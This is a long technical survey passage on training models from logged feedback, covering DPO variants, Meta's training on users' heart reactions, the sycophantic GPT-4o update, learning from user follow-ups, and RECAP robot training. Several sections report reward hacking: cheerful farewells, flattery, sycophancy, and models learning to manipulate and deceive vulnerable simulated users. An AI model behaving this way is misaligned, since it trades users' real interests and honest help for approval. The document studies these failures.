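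Huang and colleagues prove that χPO needs the data to cover only one good policy, the same condition that pessimistic methods need. They also prove that adding an imitation term to DPO does not generally make such limited coverage sufficient. The term they analyze is closely related to the one in Llama 3's loss, so Meta's fix may work well in practice without having the same guarantee. The guarantee for χPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. They show that without this assumption, no method can succeed when the data cover only one good policy.

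They tested χPO on the same kind of summaries, using a model with 1 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference is too small to be meaningful with the usual settings in the first row. χPO's advantage is that it still works well when training runs too long or the penalty is too weak. Part of this advantage comes from the comparison itself, because the same β gives χPO a stronger penalty. Still, someone who has only a log and can't test many settings on real users would benefit from a method that is less sensitive to its settings.

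### Why new text helps without new judgments

A penalty can keep a policy from drifting, but it doesn't explain how using a reward model can produce a better policy from the same stored pairs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) first proves that training with a reward model and training directly on the pairs produce the same policy under ideal conditions, meaning that reward models and policies can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the data it learned from, and neither can text generated by the policy.

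They then tried to make the two methods as similar as possible in practice. The reward model and the policy started from the same network and used the same pairs of summaries. Both methods used DPO with the same settings. For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair.

The online version still won clearly more often with the same number of training steps. An online round also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, even though the reward model was trained on the same human judgments. The stored pairs evidently contained information that DPO had not extracted.

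Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online round made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come from having more data of the same kind. The online round still helped when all the training pairs came from a single model, so the reward model didn't need unusually varied data either.

The researchers found that ordinary reward models predicted preferences on new pairs more accurately than policies acting as reward models, and were also better at picking the best of many new answers. An ordinary reward model gives one score to a whole answer, whereas a policy has to build its score from the probabilities of individual tokens.

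Their explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. They compare it to a maze, where a program can recognize a successful route just by checking that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall. To find a route itself, the program needs the right direction at every junction, and the stored comparisons may not cover every junction. A reward model can learn the simple rule first. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas DPO searches all possible policies.

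If this explanation is right, a small reward model should be enough to judge a large policy's summaries. Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked good summaries about as well as one of the same size, and that a much larger one did no better. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a small reward model could be enough for other reasons. The explanation also applies only where judging is easier than writing, so it doesn't predict an online advantage on every task.

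### When stored pairs are enough

Tajwar and colleagues found that the benefit of training a model on newly generated text depends on whether the starting model already writes the best answers often. They used simple rewards based on length to control exactly which answers were best. In one task, the shortest answers were best, but the starting model rarely wrote very short ones. Policies that trained on their own recent answers learned faster and did better. In another task, answers of average length were best, and the starting model already wrote many of those. How recent the answers were made little difference there, and offline training worked about as well.

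When the stored pairs in the first task were skewed so that most answers were much shorter than the starting model's, new text again helped, and by a larger margin. These results suggest that stored pairs are most likely to be enough when people want a model to do more often what it already does fairly often, and are less suitable when good answers are rare.

Other results support this. Tang and colleagues found that offline training on general chat matched online training when the loss trained the model only to imitate the preferred response. Swamy and colleagues found that offline DPO did about as well as a round of online training from the same starting model when that model had written all the stored summaries and GPT-4o had judged them. Both methods then trained on similar text, and offline DPO used GPT-4o's judgments directly instead of a reward model's approximation of them.

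Rafailov and colleagues had also reported that DPO matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Online methods mostly did better in later comparisons, but Meta's experience with Llama 3 is an important exception. DPO also costs less, so a developer can spend the savings on more human judgments or another round.

In March 2025, Swamy and colleagues wrote that the most capable models almost always learned from newly written answers scored by a reward model. They include Llama 3 as an example even though its reward model only selected answers to imitate, which shows how blurred the distinction between online and offline training has become. Tang and colleagues similarly note that an offline method whose data keep changing is effectively an online one.

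The move away from stored pairs is clearest in models that work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI and DeepSeek trained o1 and R1 with reinforcement learning on answers the models generated during training. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check those answers, so developers can score as many as they like without collecting more human comparisons.

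## Meta AI and GPT-4o: training chat assistants on users' reactions

Meta paid the annotators who compared Llama 3's answers. Chat companies also get free judgments when some users tap a heart or a thumb on a reply. In 2025, Meta reported training its assistant on hearts, and OpenAI added thumbs ratings to the rewards for an update to ChatGPT. The version Meta trained with the most weight on hearts said goodbye in the middle of conversations. OpenAI withdrew its update within days because the updated model flattered users.

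In both cases the feedback came from a log, but the policy wrote new replies during training. Meta fitted a reward model to the logged hearts and kept it fixed while it scored these replies. The policy could therefore try any reply during training, but no user would react to the new replies until Meta released the updated policy. Distribution shift affects the reward model because it learns from replies that older models wrote and then scores replies that are increasingly different from them.

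A reward model can go out of date quickly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes a later Meta project that built social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One of the project's reward models learned from annotators' comparisons up to late September 2024. It picked the preferred answer in 72.5% of the pairs in its newest batch, but in only 56% to 58% of those in the next three batches, which Meta collected by the end of December. On comparisons that annotators made while chatting, its accuracy fell from 61% to about 50%, which is chance level.

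### One heart per thousand replies

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked with the Meta AI chatbot, where users can press and hold a reply to choose a heart. About 0.1% of replies get a heart. The MIT team had found votes too rare to train on, but Meta AI has enough traffic for 0.1% to provide plenty of examples.

The training set had a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. The researchers raised the share of hearts to 10%, since a model trained on the original mixture could be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting one. This inflates the predictions, and for an assistant trained without any reward for hearts, the reward model predicted an average heart probability of 2.2%, roughly twenty times the live rate. The inflation does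 little harm when the model is used only to judge which of two replies is more likely to get a heart.

Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss on single replies and never compares two answers to the same prompt, so the model might learn which conversations attract hearts instead of which replies deserve them. To check this, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired answers, discarded one answer from each pair at random, and labeled the other "accepted" or "rejected". A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the pairs. This result is reassuring about the loss function, but the labels differed from Meta's. People had judged every pair in the public data set, so a label of 0 always meant that someone preferred the other answer, whereas in Meta's log it usually means that the user didn't react.

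### Predicting the live heart rate

On 5,000 later conversations, the reward model had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen reply with a heart higher than a randomly chosen reply without one 85% of the time.

Han and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict the effect of releasing a new assistant. They had ten earlier versions answer the same 10,000 prompts, averaged the predicted heart probabilities for each version, and compared these averages with the changes in heart rate that Meta had measured live. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is a strong correlation. They recommend using the score to block releases predicted to reduce the heart rate, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. This method differs from off-policy evaluation, discussed below with brain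 stimulation and tutoring, because each version wrote new answers and a learned model scored them.

None of the ten versions had been trained to raise the predicted rate of heart reactions, so the correlation shows that the score works for assistants that change for other reasons. It is much weaker evidence that the score works for a policy optimized to produce high-scoring replies.

### More hearts, lower helpfulness

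The policy started as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. It generated four answers to each prompt and was trained, with a KL penalty, on the one a reward model scored highest. Training used three reward models, each with its own set of prompts. One predicted hearts, one scored helpfulness based on annotators' comparisons, and one penalized unsafe replies. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every run, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

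Meta then ran an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions. Each group sent at least a million prompts. The table shows the rates of heart reactions in the test, assuming a baseline of exactly 0.1%, alongside measurements of the replies.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies, live | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
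| Average predicted heart probability | 2.21% | 2.60% | 2.93% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Live hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The reward model correctly predicted increases but overestimated them, at 18% and 33%.

Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These are changes in the helpfulness reward model's scores, not users' ratings, and the percentages are hard to interpret because comparisons don't determine the score's zero point. The absolute differences, 0.07 and 0.25, are more informative and show a real but modest loss. If the gap were the same on every prompt, then under the Bradley-Terry formula, annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the first version's 52% of the time and to the second's 56% of the time.

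Most of the extra hearts came from conversations about feelings, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The versions trained on hearts sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their replies were about as long as before. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so the researchers consider it useful mainly for improving tone.

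### Why the policy learned to say goodbye

The version with the largest heart weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason. It said goodbye when a user typed gibberish, and again when the user typed more. When another user greeted one of the versions trained on hearts, it replied that it had been nice chatting. Both of these versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

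Users had often given a heart as they left, to thank the assistant for a good conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to have a heart as the average reply. The good conversation led to both the farewell and the heart, but the reward model learned only that farewells and hearts went together. A policy can produce a farewell at any moment, without a good conversation before it. The MIT chatbots had the same problem with laughter and friendly greetings.

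However, farewells explain little of the increase in hearts. The share of replies containing "bye" rose by 2.1 percentage points. Even if each of those replies earned twice the usual number of hearts, they would raise the overall rate by only about 2%, compared with the 28% that Meta measured. The change in tone probably accounts for most of the increase, and it is much harder than the farewells to classify as either an improvement or reward hacking.

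A smaller weight reduced the problem. Han and colleagues saw no repeated farewells from the version with a weight of 0.1, although it also used "bye" more often. They suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, so that a farewell could be rewarded when it suits the conversation but not when it answers a greeting.

### A million prompts are not a million people

The A/B test assigned users at random, but the significance test treated every prompt as independent. One person may send dozens of prompts, and someone who gives one heart is more likely to give another, so a million prompts contain less information than they would if each came from a different person.

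Under the independence assumption, the 9.7% increase has a p-value of 0.034 and a 95% interval from 0.7% to 19%. It would lose significance at the usual 5% level if the true variance were just 17% higher. A standard estimate of the inflation is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts per person and ρ is the correlation between reactions from the same person. With ten prompts each, a correlation of 0.02 would be enough. The 28% increase is much safer, because the variance would have to be nine times higher. So the test gives good evidence that the larger weight raised the heart rate, and weak evidence for the smaller one, which is the version that Han and colleagues prefer.

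In their A/B tests, Nie and colleagues average each experimental unit's activity over a week before comparing the groups. If the units are users, this avoids counting one very active person as hundreds of independent observations.

### What silence means

Meta's reward model treated the absence of a heart as a 0, whether the user was delighted, indifferent or annoyed. People rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the model gave low scores even to justified refusals. Filtering such examples out of the training data helped only slightly, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

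Even when many users react, their feedback can mislead if satisfied and dissatisfied users react at different rates. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and that 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied ones click a thumb. The company receives 8 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, an approval rate of 29% when the true rate is 80%. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) simulated biases of this kind, and the plain average of the feedback was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical model that adjusted for topic and sentiment was wrong by only 4 to 13 points, but it needed outside information about how often satisfied users click and how much more often dissatisfied ones do.

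Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, apply a similar correction to the training of the reward model. They describe each user with two hidden yes-or-no variables, whether the reply satisfied the user and whether the user is inclined to react:

| | Inclined to react | Not inclined to react |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Reaction | Silence |
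| Not satisfied | Silence | Silence |

This borrows from the statistics of potential outcomes, which is used to reason about what would have happened under unobserved conditions. Here, the unobserved quantity is the feedback that users who didn't react would have given if they had.

Let s be the probability that the user is satisfied and t the probability that the user is inclined to react. If the two are independent for a given reply, then

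P(satisfied, given silence) = s(1 − t) / (1 − st)

Suppose users copy only answers that satisfy them, and the estimated chance of satisfaction is 60%. If half of satisfied users copy the answer to a factual question, not copying lowers that chance to 0.3/0.7, or 43%. In casual conversation, where perhaps 2% of satisfied users copy a reply, not copying lowers it only to 59.5%. An ordinary reward model would label both uncopied replies 0.

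The method trains one network to estimate s and another to estimate t. For each silent example, it calculates the probabilities of the three possible explanations, uses them as partial labels to update both networks, and repeats. A silent example in the casual conversation then counts as 59.5% positive and 40.5% negative.

Wang and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased training loss if the estimated group probabilities are correct. But the log shows only how often people react, which is the product st. A 10% reaction rate could come from a reply that satisfies half its readers, a fifth of whom react, or from one that satisfies a fifth of its readers, half of whom react. The formulas treat s and t symmetrically, so a larger log wouldn't distinguish the two cases. In practice, distinguishing them depends on assumptions built into the networks or on outside information, such as a survey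 of users who stayed silent.

They tested the method on three collections of rated answers, hiding some of the ratings to imitate missing reactions. On UltraFeedback, a set of general chat answers, the reward model explained 52% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 48% for the best rival and 15% for treating silence as dislike. The advantage over treating silence as dislike was greatest when only 10% of satisfied users reacted, the lowest rate tested. Hearts on Meta AI are far rarer than that. If half of its replies satisfied their users, only about 0.2% of those users gave a heart.

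The correction also assumes that every reaction shows approval of the reply it is attached to. Users may put a heart on a farewell because they liked the whole conversation, so the correction would not have removed Meta's problem with goodbyes.

### Using reactions to filter answers

The later Meta project tried to predict several reactions, including thumbs, hearts and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, for reasons that mostly concern when people react:

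- Users rarely gave a thumbs up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the final answer, so the model preferred long answers to useful questions.
- They often reacted at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, so the model favored flattery.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model could predict reactions by recognizing the use.
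- The model relied too much on whether the user had seemed happy earlier in the conversation.

Meta therefore used the predictions of thumbs up and continued conversation only to help rank candidate answers. It then chose some of those answers as examples for the policy to imitate. The main reward came from annotators' preferences.

Even that reward could fail under strong optimization. Seven of the eight versions Meta tested after the public launch increased engagement, but with version 12, activity per active user fell by 2.9% in the live test. A reward model for user traffic had scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65%, but the one for internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. The replies also contained many more emojis. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning, even though training aims to raise the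 reward model's score.

Fresh data also helped. In one A/B test, Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same starting point. The policy trained on conversations with the latest model produced 10.6% more activity per active user than the one trained on conversations with earlier versions. Both policies wrote new replies, so even the stored prompts can become stale.

### What users type next

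A user who leaves no reaction may still write "I said yes or no only." Unlike a missing heart reaction, that message shows what was wrong with the last reply. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) turns such follow-ups into a training signal without a reward model or preference labels.

Their method shows the model the conversation twice, once as it stood before the reply and once with the user's next message added as a hint. For each token in the logged reply, the signal is

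log [π(token, given the conversation and the next message) / π(token, given the conversation)]

If the user wanted a one-word answer, the model may give the token after "YES" a probability of 0.5 without the hint and 0.05 with it. The signal is then log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. A token that the hint makes more probable gets a positive signal. If the user changes the subject, the hint hardly affects the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from that exchange.

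The experiments used about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 real conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Both the replies and the users' messages were fixed, so the learning was strictly offline. The setup also departs from the method's theory, which assumes that the model being trained wrote the replies.

The gains were modest for most models. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its scores on tests of instruction-following, mathematics and coding improved slightly. The smaller Qwen3-4B went from 37.9% to 46.1% on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. Both models were trained on conversations selected to favor useful feedback. When Qwen3-8B was trained on a random sample instead, it gained less on AlpacaEval and its score on the difficult prompts fell slightly.

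Training Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the logged replies cut its AlpacaEval win rate from 37.9% to 18.9% and its score on the difficult prompts from 9.0 to 3.1. The older models' replies were often worse than what Qwen3-4B could already write, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations, so the useful part of the log was the users' messages.

The method cannot distinguish a reasonable correction from a harmful one. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that people could steer a continually learning model toward unsafe behavior by responding in ways that encourage it.

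### When learning from users makes a model worse

Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, also start from follow-up messages but turn them into written rules, such as "use a less technical style". The model revises its reply to follow the rules, which produces a preference pair of the new reply and the old one. Their tests mostly used simulated users. The table shows scores for two models before training, after training on all the pairs in two ordinary ways, and with their own method, UNO:

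| Model and task | Before | Imitation | DPO | UNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, short prompts, long answers | 74.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, short prompts, short answers | 72.4 | 75.0 | 72.9 | 76.3 |
| phi-4, long prompts, short answers | 46.5 | 39.0 | 32.6 | 52.6 |

The ordinary methods helped in the second row and did harm in the other two. Part of the difficulty is that feedback can differ from a model's predictions either because the user has information the model lacks or because the user is wrong, and the two cases are hard to tell apart. UNO groups similar requests and has the model predict the rules before it receives the feedback. If the predictions are close, UNO trains a small add-on to the model for that group and keeps it only if it passes a test. If they are far off, UNO trains a critic that suggests revisions while the original model writes the answer, so doubtful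 feedback can influence a reply without changing how the original model writes.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) shows how quickly bad lessons can accumulate. A model with 0.6 billion parameters shopped in a simulated store by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed successful. When these attempts were chosen by their true outcomes, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

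A second small model then made the decision instead, based on the simulated customer's reaction. It sometimes scored politeness as approval. One customer, for whom the shopper had bought nothing, wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The second model gave this message the highest possible score. Three of five runs trained on such messages on the first night and fell to almost zero, mainly because the shopper stopped completing purchases.

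An improved reader first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. With this reader, four of five runs reached 53 to 60 by day 14 but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though few of their lessons were mistaken. They were learning from only about two attempts a day, and Kongsilp leaves open whether this caused the decline.

A reader that judges conversations by the customer's reactions can't detect a failure the customer doesn't know about. In a simulated customer-service test, customers could not see the database where the agent made changes, so they sincerely thanked it for cancellations it had not made. Only 20% of the conversations that the reader accepted had succeeded. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks that a model with 1.7 billion parameters completed fell from 23% to 4%. Learning from true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, so misplaced thanks can't explain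 the whole drop. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance.

These results come from small models and simulated customers. A company that combines millions of reactions and tests each version before release is much better protected against a single bad lesson. But a larger log doesn't help when most users make the same mistake, such as approving a confident answer they can't check.

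### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains such updates on a mixture of reward signals, and this one added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

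OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. OpenAI does not estimate how much each change contributed, so the episode does not isolate the effect of thumbs ratings.

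In the usual checks before release, the updated model did well on offline tests of its abilities and behavior, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone and style, but none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI was already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. The company released the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well.

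The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, which were also a training signal, along with choices between pairs of answers and how much people used ChatGPT. In the MIT study, votes were a useful check on bots trained on other rewards, but they are a weaker check on a model that has learned to get them.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

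Afterwards OpenAI changed its release rules. The most important change is that problems of behavior, including deception, unreliability and personality, can now block a release even if the A/B results are good, and a tester's judgment can count as evidence as well as a number. This still depends on somebody recognizing the problem, which nobody had named in April. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

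### Approval today and benefit later

Before the update, Williams and Carroll (2024) had demonstrated a more extreme version of this risk in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who responded well to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

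An ordinary A/B test would probably miss this. If the vulnerable 2% went from never approving of a reply to always approving, the average approval rate would rise by two percentage points, and the change would look like an improvement.

The later evidence from real products is milder. Meta found cheerful farewells and a preference for flattery, and OpenAI found sycophancy. Neither company reported a model singling out vulnerable people, but the live results they describe are averages over all users or over types of conversation, which would not reveal such targeting.

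A weakness of all these signals is that they measure short-term approval. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

That is difficult to do with a log of reactions. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention, measured by whether a new user was still active in the second week. After adjustment for how much people used the chatbot on their first day, a heart rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. Thumbs up had a slightly weaker relationship, and thumbs down was associated with lower odds. But the 28% gain in the A/B test was a rise of only 0.028 percentage points in the heart rate. Even if hearts caused people to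 stay, an increase of that size would raise the odds by about 0.02%. The researchers also caution that slow outcomes such as retention are much harder to predict from a single reply.

Retention is also a flawed signal, since people may keep using an assistant because it flatters them. Engagement, which Nie and colleagues set out to increase, has the same weakness, and their A/B tests lasted only a week. Kongsilp proposes learning from what people do later, such as returning a purchase or canceling a booking. Customers may thank an assistant out of politeness or before they can see its mistake, and a later return can reveal the problem. However, this signal arrives late, and nobody has yet tested it over long periods of learning.

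## π*0.6: robots trained on outcome labels and human corrections

A robot's success or failure is usually clear as soon as it stops. A shirt, for example, is either folded or not. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence used such outcomes to train π\*0.6, a policy that folds laundry, assembles cardboard boxes and makes espresso. The training method is called RECAP (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, *π\*0.6*, 2025). Its log combines demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot throughout, with the robot's own attempts and with corrections, in which a person takes control partway through an attempt.

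π\*0.6 is a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. In these experiments it controlled two arms, with 50 commands a second. It first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robots, and RECAP then produced a specialist for each task.

### From outcomes to values

People label each attempt a success or a failure, and the label determines the reward at every step:

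- 0 at the last step of a successful attempt
- −C at the last step of a failed attempt, where C is a large constant
- −1 at every other step

Rewards are not discounted, so the return from any moment in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. Faster attempts therefore score higher, and failures score lowest. Labeling each attempt once is much less work than drawing curves, as people did for DeepMind's robot arm.

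A second network, the value function, learns to predict this return from the camera images and the instruction. Amin and colleagues divide the number of steps by the task's maximum length, so values run from −1 to 0, and split that range into 201 bins. The network gives each bin a probability, and training minimizes the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the return that followed in the log. For a task of up to 10,000 steps, or 200 seconds, evenly spaced bins would be one second apart.

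The value of a moment is the average over the bins. Suppose four of five attempts in the log succeeded 2,000 steps after a moment like this one, and the fifth failed. If those successes count as −0.2 each and the failure as −1, the value is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.36. A slip that makes failure more likely lowers the value immediately, even though people judge the attempt only at the end.

### From values to a yes-or-no label

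The advantage of a recorded action compares the value at that moment with the value 50 steps later:

advantage = rewards over the next 50 steps + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

Suppose the value function predicts that 2,000 steps remain. If it predicts 1,950 after 50 more steps, the robot progressed at the expected speed and the advantage is −50 − 1,950 + 2,000 = 0. If it predicts 1,900 instead, the advantage is +50. If the robot drops a sleeve and the prediction rises to 2,100, the advantage is −150.

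Each action then gets a positive label if its advantage is above a threshold for the task, and a negative label otherwise. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts was positive. For T-shirts and shorts they lowered the share to 10%, because the policy learned from demonstrations was reliable but slow.

The policy receives the label as text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". It learns to reproduce all the actions in the log, good and bad, given the images, the instruction and the label. When the robot is running, the input always contains the positive label.

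### Why asking for "positive" works

Let π_ref be the mixture of people and older policies that produced the log, and let "yes" stand for a positive label. The improved policy is

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) × [π_ref(a | yes) / π_ref(a)]^β

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is the share of positive labels for that action divided by the share for all actions. At β = 1 the formula reduces to π_ref(a | yes), which is what the policy produces when its input includes the label "positive".

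Suppose a robot facing a flat shirt can grip it in three places, and 40% of all the recorded grips have a positive label:

| Grip | Share of the log | Positive labels | New policy, β = 1 | New policy, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hem | 50% | 30% | 37.5% | 22.5% |
| Sleeve | 30% | 70% | 52.5% | 73.5% |
| Collar | 20% | 20% | 10% | 4% |

For the sleeve, the ratio is 70/40 = 1.75, and 30% × 1.75 = 52.5%. At β = 2 the ratio is squared, and the results need rescaling to add up to 100%.

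This resembles the exact solution for a KL penalty, with the chance of a positive label replacing the exponential of the reward. However, a larger β now moves the policy further from the log. An action that never appears in the log still has zero probability. Amin and colleagues cite a proof that the new policy is at least as good as the log's mixture if the chance of a positive label rises with the advantage. The proof assumes true advantages, but training uses the value function's estimates.

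Using values of β above 1 requires the network to also learn π_ref(a) without a label, so training omits the label 30% of the time. High values of β can push the robot toward extreme, aggressive movements, so Amin and colleagues mostly used β = 1 and controlled the policy through the threshold.

### Corrections always count as positive

RECAP labels every action in a human correction positive, even if its estimated advantage is below the threshold. Amin and colleagues found this useful in practice and consider it reasonable if experts always give good corrections. RECAP still uses the value function to label the robot's own actions before the takeover, rather than automatically labeling them negative.

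Amin and colleagues expect corrections to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone, but not to teach it everything. When a person takes control, it disrupts the robot's movement, and even experts correct inconsistently. Corrections also do little to improve subtler qualities such as overall speed, which the robot has to learn from its own attempts.

Human corrections can also make a mistake look harmless. If a person saves an attempt that was about to fail and the attempt is labeled a success, the value function learns that such moments tend to end well, even though they do so only when someone is there to help.

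### Why not policy gradients or weighted regression?

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO raise the probability of actions that turned out well, so they need to calculate the probability of each action. π\*0.6 generates movements by flow matching, which turns random noise into a movement through a series of small adjustments. The probability of the resulting movement is hard to calculate. PPO also works best with fresh data after every few updates, which real robots can't provide.

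Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) avoids both problems, but it gives actions with low advantages very little weight. Amin and colleagues object that this wastes much of the log. RECAP also trains the policy on bad actions, so that it learns what a negative label means. *Meituan-Robotics-0*, a 2026 report on a robot model for desktop tasks, describes a use of RECAP that leaves this part out. The policy trained only on successful attempts, although the value function learned from a wider set.

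Amin and colleagues compared RECAP, AWR and PPO on only one task, T-shirts and shorts, using the data collected for RECAP. RECAP had by far the highest throughput. AWR reached a reasonable success rate but was much slower. PPO was stable only with very small updates, and then performed poorly. AWR and PPO both started from π0.6, an earlier model that had not trained with advantage labels. Amin and colleagues note that using RECAP's data slightly favored these two methods, because the data included better examples collected while running RECAP.

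### The value of past behavior

The value function predicts how the logged attempts continued, which may be much worse than what was possible. Suppose a robot can start folding a box with either fold A or fold B. After fold A, past attempts took another 100 seconds on average. After fold B, they took 120 seconds because the robot usually fumbled the next flap, but a clean attempt would take only 60. RECAP favors fold A. Q-learning assumes the best available action at every later step, so with accurate estimates it would favor fold B.

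Another round of RECAP may correct this if the robot learns not to fumble the flap. But the robot must still try the second fold often enough for the improvement to appear in the log.

RECAP avoids the main danger of offline Q-learning, which is that bootstrapping can spread overestimates backward through the log. It trains its value function only on returns that actually occurred. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator is less optimal than a Q-function, but they chose it because it was simple and very reliable.

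Results still depend on how well the value function recognizes progress. In *Robo-ValueRL*, Xia, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave the value function a memory of earlier images, which DeepMind's reward model lacked. They then labeled actions as low, neutral or high quality. They report that, with 240 hours of mixed-quality demonstrations, these labels improved offline success rates over plain imitation by 26% on inserting a chip and 34% on taking blocks apart. Policies did better when the value function ordered the stages of a task correctly and distinguished good actions from bad ones.

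### Offline learning in rounds

RECAP alternates between collecting data with a fixed policy and training on a fixed log. During collection, the current policy runs on the robots, people label its attempts and sometimes take over, and the new recordings are added to the log. DeepMind's arm and Llama 3 also learned from logs that grew between rounds.

Each round trains on all the data collected so far for the task. Both networks restart from their pretrained versions instead of the previous round's, which Amin and colleagues found useful for preventing gradual drift.

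The paper reports success rates and throughput, the number of successes per hour. A robot that takes 100 seconds per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time has a throughput of about 32. One that takes 60 seconds and succeeds 80% of the time has a throughput of 48, so throughput can rise while reliability falls. The gains below are relative to a version of π\*0.6 that had trained on demonstrations of the task but not on its own attempts.

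| Task | Time limit | New data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 attempts, plus 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 attempts, plus 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
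| Box assembly | 600 s | Two rounds of 600 attempts, plus 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled, about 90% success at folding and at labeling |

The final policy also beat π0.6 and the version of π\*0.6 without further training on the task. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry. On the box task, throughput fell after the first round and doubled only after the second, so results from a single round would have been misleading. Most of the remaining failures on that task were timeouts.

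The laundry policy improved without human corrections, which is good evidence that outcome labels alone can improve a policy. For espresso and boxes, every round included corrections, so it's unclear how much the corrections contributed to the largest gains.

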